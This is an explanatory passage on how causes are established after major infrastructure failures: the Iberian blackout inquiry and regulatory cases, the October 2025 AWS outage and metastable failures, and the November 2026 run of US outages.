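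The panel described itself as independent of this dispute, and its two leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not affected. But the members who helped to write the report included experts from Red Eléctrica, from the French grid operator RTE and from CNMC, the Spanish regulator for energy and competition. None came from the generators or distributors, which could only supply data and comment at workshops. This helps to explain why those companies were slow to trust the panel with their records. It does not make the report wrong, and the report criticises Spanish rules and manual switching quite openly.

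All the parties said publicly that the blackout had several causes, but they still looked for a main one. A year after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2026) released a documentary that describes a high-level meeting held soon after the power returned. According to the documentary, people at the meeting already spoke of one plant as the origin, and the investigation later gave this plant special importance in the chronology. Others have repeatedly denied that the plant was the origin. As in the cold store example, which event comes first depends on when the inquiry starts. The panel's inquiry starts at 12:32:00, when it saw no notable oscillations. If an inquiry starts at 12:03, the first suspect is the equipment that caused the first oscillation, which Red Eléctrica places at a power plant in Badajoz.

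### The regulator's cases

The panel declined to decide who was at fault. "We are not a judicial body," Cortinas said in October 2025, according to ECO News' *The Iberian blackout was the worst in Europe* (2025). He left the question to the Spanish authorities. CNMC later told the Congreso de los Diputados that the panel had not assigned responsibility or interpreted the rules, and that CNMC's work on the panel had complemented its own investigations.

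ENTSO-E had promised to use the record owners' data only for its technical inquiry, but employees of CNMC, which could fine those owners, sat on the panel. Whether or not any data reached CNMC through them, a company's lawyers could reasonably have advised caution about sharing data in May 2025. A technical inquiry needs people to be frank about their mistakes, and the prospect of a penalty discourages that.

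CNMC opened its first cases on 17 April 2026. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that one was against Red Eléctrica, over its duties as grid operator, and 19 concerned power plants belonging to companies such as Endesa, Iberdrola, Naturgy and Repsol. CNMC opened more within a week, some about conduct on other days. CNMC (2026) stressed that opening the cases did not in itself attribute the blackout to the companies, because it had several causes.

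As with Sarao's conviction after the flash crash, a penalty would settle whether a company broke a rule, but not whether it helped to cause the blackout. A plant's records may prove that it missed its 75% target over a month, while its effect on the voltage at 12:33 remains uncertain. Conversely, the rules that permitted 435 kV and required a fixed power factor were both important branches of the panel's tree, but a plant or operator that followed them did not commit an offence. A list of penalties would therefore leave out most of what the rule-makers contributed to the blackout.

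It can also be hard to tell who committed a breach. In recommendations published in March, CNMC (2026) pointed out that grid connections shared by several producers are complex. The transformer near Granada was a shared connection for wind, solar and solar-thermal plants. When a relay on shared equipment disconnects all the plants, each owner can say that someone else was responsible for the relay's setting.

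The cases can last between nine and eighteen months, depending on how serious the alleged breach is. *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (Qué!, 2026) reported that in October 2026 CNMC expected to close about fifty of them in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reported that CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica over coordination that same month and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring power.

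By 3 December CNMC had calculated its first proposed penalties. They were for minor breaches, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Only three cases involved very serious breaches, and two of these were against Iberdrola and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) added that CNMC might reduce some charges from serious to minor. The first penalties will therefore indicate little about CNMC's view of the main dispute between the operator and the large generators.

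Anyone seeking compensation for losses in the blackout has a harder task than CNMC. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant's conduct caused the loss, and the defendant can point to seven other branches of the tree, the missing recordings and the uncertain order of events. Meanwhile, in August 2026 CNMC set the cost of restoring the power supply at €38.7 million and added it to customers' electricity bills, according to Público's *La CNMC fija el coste de reposición posapagón en 38,7 millones* (2026). Consumer groups objected, and CNMC replied that it had no authority to charge it to the state budget.

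## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database. Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours. Uptime Institute's *AWS outage* (2025) lists Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and Robinhood among the services that stopped or slowed badly, and reports more than 16 million complaints to the website Downdetector.

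AWS owned the systems where the failure began and those it reached first, so it could collect the records without asking anyone else, unlike the investigators of the flash crash and the Spanish blackout. It published a cause within days. Its customers had almost none of these records, and some companies did not know they depended on AWS.

### How the address disappeared

AWS groups its data centres into regions, the oldest and busiest of which is us-east-1 in Northern Virginia. Customers there can rent a database service called DynamoDB, and AWS runs many of its own services on it. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request.

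These addresses change constantly as AWS adds machines and removes faulty ones, so software keeps the directory up to date. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one copy fails. The outage began with the following sequence. (The plan numbers are invented, because AWS did not publish any.)

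1. The first Enactor picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts applying it to a long list of addresses. It meets unusual delays and keeps retrying.
2. The Planner continues to produce newer plans.
3. A second Enactor picks up plan 150, makes the same check, and quickly applies the plan to the whole list.
4. The second Enactor starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
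5. The first Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. Its check is now out of date, but it checks only once, at the start.
6. The clean-up deletes plan 100. Because this plan is now in use, every numerical address listed under DynamoDB's name disappears.
7. The deletion leaves the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor can apply a newer plan. Engineers have to repair it by hand.

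Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process reaches a step first. If the first Enactor had updated DynamoDB's address before the second did, plan 150 would have replaced plan 100, as intended.

Both Enactors followed their rules, and the rules were sensible. Retrying prevents a brief delay from leaving part of the list on an old plan, and without a clean-up, old plans would pile up. But the single check was safe only if a plan was still fairly new when the Enactor finished applying it, and the clean-up was safe only if no very old plan was in use. Because of the long delay, neither condition held.

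Surfing Complexity's *AWS reinvent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a blog post about a later AWS conference talk, lists five mechanisms that interacted in the failure: the multiple Enactors, locks, the clean-up, all-or-nothing updates, and a way to return quickly to an earlier plan. AWS had added each of them to improve reliability, so Perrow's warning about extra safety equipment applies here. With only one Enactor, there would have been no race between Enactors, but its failure would have stopped all updates.

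At least two small changes would each have prevented the outage. The Enactor could have checked the plan's age again as part of each update, or the clean-up could have skipped any plan still in use. The second change would have left DynamoDB with an outdated list of machines for a while, rather than an empty one.

### Three periods of trouble

AWS divides the outage into three overlapping periods. All times are Pacific time, three hours behind Virginia.

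| Period | What customers experienced | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Programs could not connect to DynamoDB | The empty address record |
| 2:25 a.m. to 1:50 p.m. | New servers did not start, or started without a working network connection | Backlogs in the systems that launch and connect servers |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Connections failed at some load balancers | Health checks that failed on working machines |

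Engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. and restored all the records by 2:25 a.m. Computers store DNS answers for a short time, so customers reconnected gradually over the next 15 minutes.

The second period of the outage involved EC2, the service through which AWS rents out virtual servers. Servers already running kept running. But to start a new one on a physical machine, EC2 needs a lease on that machine, a registration that expires unless a control program renews it. The program checks every machine every few minutes, and the check depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the checks failed and the leases slowly ran out. Because the leases took time to expire, EC2 would probably have suffered little harm if DynamoDB had been repaired within a few minutes.

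When DynamoDB came back, the control program tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other fixes, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the control program's computers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again. A second system, which gives new servers their network settings, then had to clear its own backlog, which took until 10:36 a.m.

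The late network settings caused the third problem. A load balancer shares requests among several servers, and a health checker removes any that do not respond. The health checker was putting new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. It removed them from the directory when they failed a check, then restored them when they passed the next one. These constant changes overloaded the health checker, and its delays set off an automatic safeguard that took more capacity out of service. Engineers switched off the safeguard at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors.

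Customers also had trouble reporting problems. AWS had designed its support website to bypass an account-data system if that system did not respond successfully. Instead, the system returned invalid answers that locked out legitimate users. Birch's program in the cold store example had a similar weakness, since it could handle a missing price but not an old one.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

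The outage continued after the address was repaired because EC2's control program was by then creating its own overload. Engineers call this a metastable failure, one that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common framework for such failures, based on examples from years of operating large systems. In this framework, a system under fairly high load looks healthy but is vulnerable. A temporary trigger overloads it, and a sustaining effect, such as repeated requests, then keeps it overloaded.

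The capacities and loads in the following example come from *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), but the timings are invented. A server can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. If a sender gets no answer within one second, it sends the request once more, and the server processes both copies. Another job on the same machine then cuts the server's capacity to 600 requests a second for ten seconds.

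| Seconds since the slowdown began | Capacity per second | Requests per second | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| 7 to 10 | 600 | 1,400 | 3,100 |
| 10 to 70 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 27,100 |

At first the queue grows by only 100 requests a second. After six seconds, new requests wait more than a second for an answer, and a second later their senders begin to repeat them, which doubles the load to 1,400 requests a second. When the other job ends, the server recovers its full capacity. But it uses all of that capacity on answers that arrive too late to be useful, so every sender still sends twice and the queue keeps growing.

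If the slowdown had lasted only five seconds, the queue would have reached 500. Nobody would have sent a second copy, and the queue would have cleared in less than two seconds.

A small cut in demand would not end the failure. If customers make 600 new requests a second, repeats still bring the load to 1,200. The queue shrinks only if new requests fall below 500 a second, although the server easily handled 700 before the slowdown. Huang and colleagues show more generally that a system always recovers once the trigger is gone if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which the failure can amplify the overload. That factor is two with one repeat per request and three with two repeats. If repeats are unlimited, no load guarantees recovery.

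Many operators run above the limit because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores copies of recent answers, might handle 90% of requests, so the operator can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle.

Bronson and colleagues had presented simplified examples from Facebook but no data on how common metastable failures were. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for temporary triggers, growing workloads and typical remedies. They found 21 metastable failures and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. The Twitter failure began with a test at peak load. Longer queues made the software spend more time clearing its memory, which lengthened the queues further. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS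 outages of the previous decade were metastable.

Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures taken from public reports, and operators reduced the load directly in over 55% of those failures. Engineers' errors and undetected bugs made up about 45% of the triggers. These counts show that the same pattern recurs at very different companies. They can't be used to estimate its share of all failures, because companies mostly publish reports on severe ones. Many of the reports had little detail, and Huang and colleagues had to judge which failures to include.

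*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this research describes symptoms, such as overload, without explaining them. The paper attributes the fault to the way components interact: each one tries to stabilise itself after a disturbance and destabilises another in the process. In the paper's simulation, a server could process 35 requests per step and normally received 30, while a second program resent unanswered requests every four steps. After a large enough surge in demand, the backlog kept growing without limit, even though the surge had ended.

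This explanation suggests a better remedy than turning customers away. The failure ends if the server handles first requests before repeats. In the example above, the server would answer all 700 new requests in time, senders would stop repeating them, and the remaining capacity would clear the old queue.

The trigger for the failure of EC2's control program was gone by 2:25 a.m., but the program's own unfinished work kept it overloaded. This made the failure metastable, and AWS describes it as "congestive collapse". The empty address record was a different kind of failure, because the software was stuck and no feedback loop was adding to its work.

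The load balancers are harder to classify. Farahbakhsh and colleagues include oscillations in the number of active servers among metastable failures, and the health checks caused a similar oscillation. But new servers were still getting their network settings late when engineers switched off the safeguard, so the trigger was still present. Nobody can tell from AWS's account whether the oscillation would have stopped by itself an hour later.

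Five months before the outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Amazon's research website, showed how an engineer could build models that predict when a service is vulnerable. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) later described a way to detect self-sustaining cascades by deliberately introducing faults and piecing together how their effects spread.

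### Faults between separately built systems

AWS built both the health checker and the system that delivered network settings too late for it. Such mismatches are easier to miss when separate teams or organisations build the two systems. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari et al., 2023) studies failures in which each system behaves correctly by its own specification but the two make incompatible assumptions. In one incident at Google, a monitoring system reported zero resource use because somebody had deregistered a monitor. A quota system took the zero as the expected load and cut the resources of the service that manages user accounts. YouTube and Gmail were among the services affected.

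Tang and colleagues examined 55 public reports of cloud incidents, 20 each from Google and Microsoft and 15 from AWS, and attributed 11 of the incidents (20%) to such mismatches. These 11 incidents lasted between ten minutes and 19 hours, and eight of them also disrupted other services. The percentage is uncertain because many reports were vague, and reclassifying three incidents would reduce it to 15%. Only four of the 11 reports mentioned a change to the code that connects the two systems.

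Tang and colleagues then studied seven open-source programs that companies often use together. In a random sample of 360 serious issues that mentioned at least two of the programs, they found 120 failures caused by mismatches and 26 that they call dependency failures, in which one system stops working and another cannot cope. Existing tests were poorly suited to finding mismatches. Only 6% of the integration tests for Spark, a data-processing program, covered its connections to other systems.

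One of the 120 cases closely resembles a retry overload. Flink, a program for processing streams of data, requested computing resources from another program, YARN, every half second and was designed to expect a response within that time. When a large request took longer, Flink requested the outstanding amount again plus more, and soon had thousands of requests waiting. Two services from the same provider can also respond to demand at different speeds. *RetryGuard* (2025) reports an experiment with AWS services in which Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, adapted almost immediately to a change in traffic, while DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise. The mismatch raised the customer's DynamoDB bill by about 20%.

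The AWS outage as a whole does not fit Tang and colleagues' definition of a mismatch between systems, because the race condition occurred inside one system and EC2's loss of its database was a dependency failure. The health checker, which put servers into service before their network settings had arrived, comes closer to fitting the definition.

### What customers could see

A customer's program could not detect that a clean-up had deleted a plan. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that the empty record made DynamoDB appear to have vanished for every service in the region that used it, inside or outside AWS.

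Even ThousandEyes, a company that monitors the internet from many locations, had trouble interpreting the signs. On the day of the outage, it reported that the disruption began at about 12:55 a.m. and appeared to clear by 2:35 a.m., and that it saw no related network events. Four days later, ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) dated the first symptom to 11:49 p.m., when data began to go missing at the edge of AWS's network. The company's measurements were good evidence that the fault lay inside AWS, but its explanation of the race condition came from AWS's summary and so does not independently confirm that summary.

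Many of the affected companies had no contract with AWS. According to TechTarget's *AWS cloud outage reveals vendor concentration risk*, some stopped working because their software suppliers, payment processors or login services relied on us-east-1. These are second-order dependencies, like Cedar's on Alder in the cold store example. A company can ask its suppliers about them, but those suppliers also depend on other suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025) reports that businesses have no easy way to assess the whole chain, and that small customers have little power to negotiate better terms with a provider as large as AWS.

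The risk analysis company CyberCube gave a preliminary estimate of the outage's cost of $38 million to $581 million, according to Bloomberg Government, while Uptime Institute mentions estimates in the billions. Insurance policies often impose a waiting period before they cover a supplier's failure, so many companies may have had to bear the losses from a short interruption themselves.

Customers could also unknowingly add to the problem. Payette (2025), in *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*, advised people not to keep checking failed apps, because returning demand can overload a service as it restarts. Repeatedly refreshing a page has much the same effect as a program retrying its requests.

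### The published root cause

AWS gave different causes as the day went on. In its first short account, quoted in heise online's *Amazon Web Services* (2025), AWS said engineers had identified DNS as the trigger at about 12:26 a.m. The full summary puts this at 12:38 a.m. At 8:43 a.m., according to SiliconANGLE (2025), AWS announced that it had found the root cause of the network problems. TribLive reported that this was the subsystem that monitors the health of load balancers. In the full summary, AWS instead named the race condition.

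These statements are compatible. The health checks explained the errors customers were having at 8:43 a.m., and the race condition explained the loss of DynamoDB nine hours earlier. But customers could only repeat what they had been told. After the outage, *AWS outage resolved, Duke services restored*, a notice from Duke University's computing department, still attributed it to a failure of an internal monitoring system.

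The race condition convincingly explains the first period. AWS could follow the same plan through the Planner, two Enactors and the clean-up without asking another company for records. It published its summary three days after the outage, while ENTSO-E's panel took more than five months to publish its factual report on the Spanish blackout.

Outsiders have to rely on AWS's summary of the outage, which is incomplete. As The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out, the summary does not explain why the first Enactor was so slow. Without that delay, the race would not have happened that night. The summary also omits how long the defect had existed and why AWS had no procedure for recovering EC2's leases. It is inconsistent about EC2's recovery as well. In different places, it gives 5:28 a.m. and 10:37 a.m. as the time when new servers began to start successfully, and 12:01 p.m. as the start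 of recovery. An independent investigator would want the underlying records to work out which delays caused the others.

The race is a less satisfactory root cause for the other 11 and a half hours, because any long loss of DynamoDB could have caused EC2's leases to run out and set off the same overload. Huang and colleagues argue that the root cause of a metastable failure is the behaviour of the whole system rather than a particular bug. AWS's planned changes reflect this better than the root cause it named. Besides a fix for the race, they include tests of the recovery of EC2's leases, limits on new work when queues are long, and a cap on how much capacity a load balancer can remove.

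The concentration of customers in one region, along with the software race, helps explain why so many companies failed together. Riddle and O'Brien (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that the outage exposed an "increasingly concentrated system". According to Uptime Institute, us-east-1 is AWS's oldest region and usually its cheapest, and it attracts a disproportionate share of customers. If these customers had been spread more evenly among regions, the same race would have harmed far fewer of them.

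AWS lists 18 public summaries of major incidents since 2011, and the titles of 11 name Northern Virginia or US-East. AWS publishes a summary when an incident has a broad and significant impact on customers, which is more likely when the fault is in its busiest region, so the count does not prove that the region is less reliable than others.

Uptime Institute puts the responsibility on customers. AWS tells them that regions can fail, and applications that could run in more than one region continued to work. Most affected customers had probably decided that running in several regions was not worth the extra cost and complexity. That was reasonable for many, since 29 of the 116 cloud regions that Uptime Institute studied had no problems in 2024. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes an engineer's calculation that availability was 99.95% over five years, including the outage.

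This argument is fair to companies that chose a single region, but not to those that did not know their suppliers had done so. It also does not cover dependencies that AWS itself created. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia. A company that had kept its data in another region could still lose access to it. AWS promised to look for further ways to avoid similar events, but its list of specific changes does not include fixing this defect or making other regions less dependent on Northern Virginia.

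## The run of American outages in November 2026

When AWS failed, many companies lost services at once, but nobody doubted that it was a single event. Thirteen months later, five large American organisations lost important systems within six days, and it was unclear whether this was one event or five.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) dates the first outage to 11 November, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) dates its start to 12 November. Hanson (2026) points out in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the organisations have largely had to investigate themselves, so the causes in the table are those the owners reported.

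| Date | Owner and effect | Cause the owner stated | What the owner published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft: email and other Microsoft 365 services failed worldwide for almost 24 hours | A hidden Windows defect, exposed by maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand | A 15-page report |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA): no departures nationwide for more than four hours | A router that a technician forced onto a flawed fibre-optic line | A page of questions and answers, then testimony to Congress |
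| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase: customers had trouble reaching their accounts, and some payments involving other banks were slow | A software bug in a hardware system on its own premises | A short statement |
| 17 November | Apple: the App Store, iCloud and Apple Pay failed for some users | An internal update | A short statement |
| 17–20 November | National Security Agency (NSA): its internal network for classified information went down | Scheduled routine maintenance | A short statement |

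Microsoft gave the fullest explanation. The defect existed only in a configuration that its email service used, and it made servers stop responding under heavy load. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. According to Hanson's account of Microsoft's preliminary report, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding at the worst point, and load tests had missed the defect partly because they focused on weaker hardware.

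### Several owners of one ground stop

The FAA's explanation took longer because the failed network involved at least three organisations. L3Harris, a contractor, runs the network and was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, made the router.

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, radar and radio connections became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that equipment was sending roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded older parts of the network. The FAA traced the attempts to El Dorado and to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised once L3Harris had blocked both.

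On 1 December the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October. They returned on 13 November. The fibre-optic line was faulty and the router would not configure properly, but a technician "ultimately forced it through", according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

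L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and asked the manufacturer to change its software. Juniper had already said its device worked as the installer had configured it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that a router error and inadequate network monitoring had both contributed, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

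Each of these factors could pass the counterfactual test. L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, so installing a router is not enough by itself to cause a ground stop. The companies disagree about which of the unusual conditions at El Dorado mattered most, and each company's answer would make the other responsible for the fix.

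None of this explains why the FAA's failure came a day after Microsoft's and three days before JPMorgan's. People proposed four explanations for the whole run: coincidence, one outage causing another, a coordinated attack, and hurried patching of flaws that AI tools had found.

### How surprising are five outages in six days?

Mark Giles of Ookla, the company behind the complaints website Downdetector, said in an interview that the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence" (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, also saw very little in common between the incidents (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that each outage had a different cause.

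An illustrative calculation can test whether coincidence is plausible. Assume that major outages happen independently, at an average rate of one every six days. The rate is an assumption, though it matches the five in 30 days that Ookla told Walker was typical. The number of outages in a given six-day period then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and the probability of five or more is

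1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.0037

or about 0.4%. That sounds like strong evidence against coincidence, but nobody had picked 12 to 17 November in advance. A year contains about 61 separate six-day blocks, and the probability that at least one of them has five or more outages is about 20%, or one year in five. Even this is too low, because a run can begin in the middle of a block. If the six days can start at any time, such a run happens in about one year in two.

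The answer also depends heavily on the assumed rate.

| Assumed average rate | Five or more in a given six days | In at least one of 61 fixed blocks | In any six days of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 12 days | 0.02% | 1% | About 4% |
| One every six days | 0.4% | 20% | About 50% |
| One every three days | 5% | 96% | Over 99% |

Attention after the first outage can raise the rate of reported outages even if systems fail no more often. After the Microsoft and FAA outages, journalists and officials were looking for more. They added a United Airlines problem on 16 November that lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*), and sign-in trouble at the hotel company Marriott the next day. In a quiet month, few people other than the two companies' customers would have heard of either. If including such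 incidents doubles the rate, a run of five can be expected every year.

A fair count of major outages needs a definition of "major" set beforehand. Downdetector's existing definition is more than 50,000 reports from the United States about one company in a day. By that standard, the week had four major outages, and two other weeks in the past year had more. News coverage may still raise the count, since people who have just read about outages are probably quicker to report a slow app.

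These figures make coincidence plausible, but they cast some doubt on whether large outages are independent of one another. Giles said that large outages happen a little more than once a week on average. If they were independent, a calendar week with five or more should occur only once every two or three years, but Downdetector recorded two such weeks in one year. One was Christmas week, when unusual demand may have strained many systems at once. Two weeks are too few to prove much, but large outages may cluster for ordinary reasons such as high demand.

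### Little sign of a chain or an attack

The order of events gives little reason to think that one outage caused the next. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) puts the end of the disruption at 16:10 UTC (11:10 a.m. Eastern) on 13 November, more than four hours before the FAA's trouble began. An attempt to install the El Dorado router had also failed three weeks earlier, so at least part of that problem existed before Microsoft's servers stopped. A supplier that two of the owners unknowingly shared could still link their outages, as the AWS outage showed, but nobody has identified one.

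In one clear case, trouble spread between owners. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that customers of several other banks had difficulties on 16 November. JPMorgan insisted that this was "not a systemic issue", because other banks were affected only in transactions with JPMorgan. U.S. Bank warned that some payments through Zelle, a money-transfer service that several banks own, might be late, while Zelle's operator said its network was fully operational. These statements are compatible, because a payment needs a working bank at both ends and can fail even when the network and one of the banks are working.

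Members of both parties in Congress feared that foreign adversaries were behind the outages, according to *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026). On 18 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that officials had seen no orchestrated foreign attack. The FBI's deputy director said there was no sign of malicious activity in any of the incidents, and that the bureau's cyber teams had been involved "from day one". Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was 98% confident that adversaries were not responsible.

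All the companies denied a cyberattack as well. Their agreement is fairly good evidence because these organisations keep separate records, but outsiders can't inspect the evidence behind it. Officials had also weakened their own credibility. Duffy and Mullin each gave varying explanations of the ground stop, and Mullin suggested on television that AI might be responsible. A cyberattack did breach an unclassified CIA system around this time, but nobody has linked it to the outages.

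### Patching as a shared condition

A patch is a software change that fixes a flaw, but it can also break something that worked. AI tools now find flaws much faster than before, so administrators have to install more patches and have less time to test each one. If patches broke systems at several organisations in the same week, the run of outages would be a common-cause failure, even though each organisation broke its own system.

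Senator Mark Warner, a senior member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, holds this view. In eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026), he describes enormous pressure to patch flaws immediately, "often all at once". Clayton told Congress that the rate of patching was increasing and that people should expect some disruption. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a newspaper report, based on three sources, that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that AI-driven patches were behind the outages. The executives may well know what caused the outages at their own banks, but they are hardly in a position to know what caused those at Apple or the FAA.

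The explanation fits the NSA best. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and authorities had issued an alert in October. Clayton said in a television interview that some systems, including some at the NSA, did not restart properly after the patching that followed. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same account. The NSA's statement mentioned only maintenance.

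The patching explanation does not fit the FAA, which was replacing old copper connections with fibre. The other three cases are undecided. Microsoft traced its defect to a fix it had begun installing in July, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that the company did not say what the fix was for. If it closed a security flaw, Microsoft's outage gives the explanation some support, though a fix begun in July is little evidence of a rush in November. JPMorgan has not said how its bug arose, and Apple has not said why it made its update.

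Clayton also called the outages separate in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). This is consistent with his remarks on patching if he meant only that organisations are changing their systems more often and some changes go wrong. Nobody has published evidence for the stronger claim that one faulty patch, or one urgent deadline, affected several of the five.

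The weaker claim is about rates, so the earlier calculation applies. If hurried patching doubled the rate to one major outage every three days, five in a given six days would be about 14 times as likely, so the run is some evidence for a higher rate. But at that rate there should be about ten major outages in a month, and Ookla counted three in the 30 days to mid-November. Giles also said that October had been quiet and that, apart from the pandemic years, outages had become rarer since about 2022. By then, AI tools had been finding thousands of flaws for months, so a large general effect should already have been visible. A short burst of bad patches in November is still possible.

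Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything". That was still a fair description of the run as a whole in early December. Coincidence is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions, and good evidence supports the patching explanation in one case out of five.

### The records that could settle it

The most useful records would be the owners' change logs, which show what each organisation changed, when, why and who approved it. If one faulty patch was responsible, several logs should show a change to the same component shortly before the failures. If haste was the cause, the logs should list different patches with unusually little testing. An attack might appear as an unapproved change. Lists of suppliers and software components would show whether any of the five shared a dependency they had not noticed.

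Patch times can also rule out possible causes. On 17 November, American authorities urged organisations to install an important update to Java, another widely used programming language. Three of the five outages had begun by then, so a response to that notice could not have caused them.

Investigators would also need logs from organisations that did not fail. Suppose 90% of large organisations install some security patch in any given week. The probability that five chosen at random have all done so is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so finding a recent patch in all five logs would prove very little. The evidence against a particular patch would be much stronger if organisations that installed it failed more often than those that waited.

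Each owner holds its own logs. The FAA, L3Harris and possibly the router's manufacturer each have some of the logs for the ground stop. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but their hearings on 1 and 2 December concerned only the ground stop. The NSA's logs are likely to be classified. Mullin planned to ask companies to warn customers before large upgrades, which would give outsiders some future patch times, but he stressed that the warnings would be voluntary.

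Hanson reports that no federal agency has published an account examining the outages together. The Cyber Safety Review Board was the obvious body to do so, but it has had no members since the Trump administration dismissed them in January 2025. Its remit covered serious harm to computer systems whether or not hackers were involved, but all three of its completed reviews concerned security. It also had no subpoena power, so it could have asked the five owners for their logs but not forced them to comply.

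Two bills would create a successor. In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board with subpoena power. On 17 November, the day the Apple and NSA systems failed, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up an investigations board inside the federal cybersecurity agency. Both bills went to committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before 3 January 2027.

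## How an investigator's method affects the cause reported

Even with every owner's records, a board would have to decide which recorded events to call causes. Investigators have formal methods for this, but habits, deadlines and legal limits also affect how far back they look.

### One derailment, three methods

On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed at points near Grayrigg, in north-west England. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously injured. Points have two movable rails that divert trains from one track to another, and metal bars keep those rails the right distance apart. At Grayrigg all the bars had failed. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found that three factors had combined. A joint on one bar had failed, passing wheels had struck a rail because the gap on one side of the points was too wide, and a manager had forgotten an inspection five days earlier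 that should have found the damage.

*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) analysed the RAIB's report with three methods. One was the version of the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model that Australia's transport investigators use. Reason's model represents a system's defences as slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in them line up. In the Australian version, the analyst sorts findings into levels, from individual actions up to the organisation, and draws arrows to show what influenced what.

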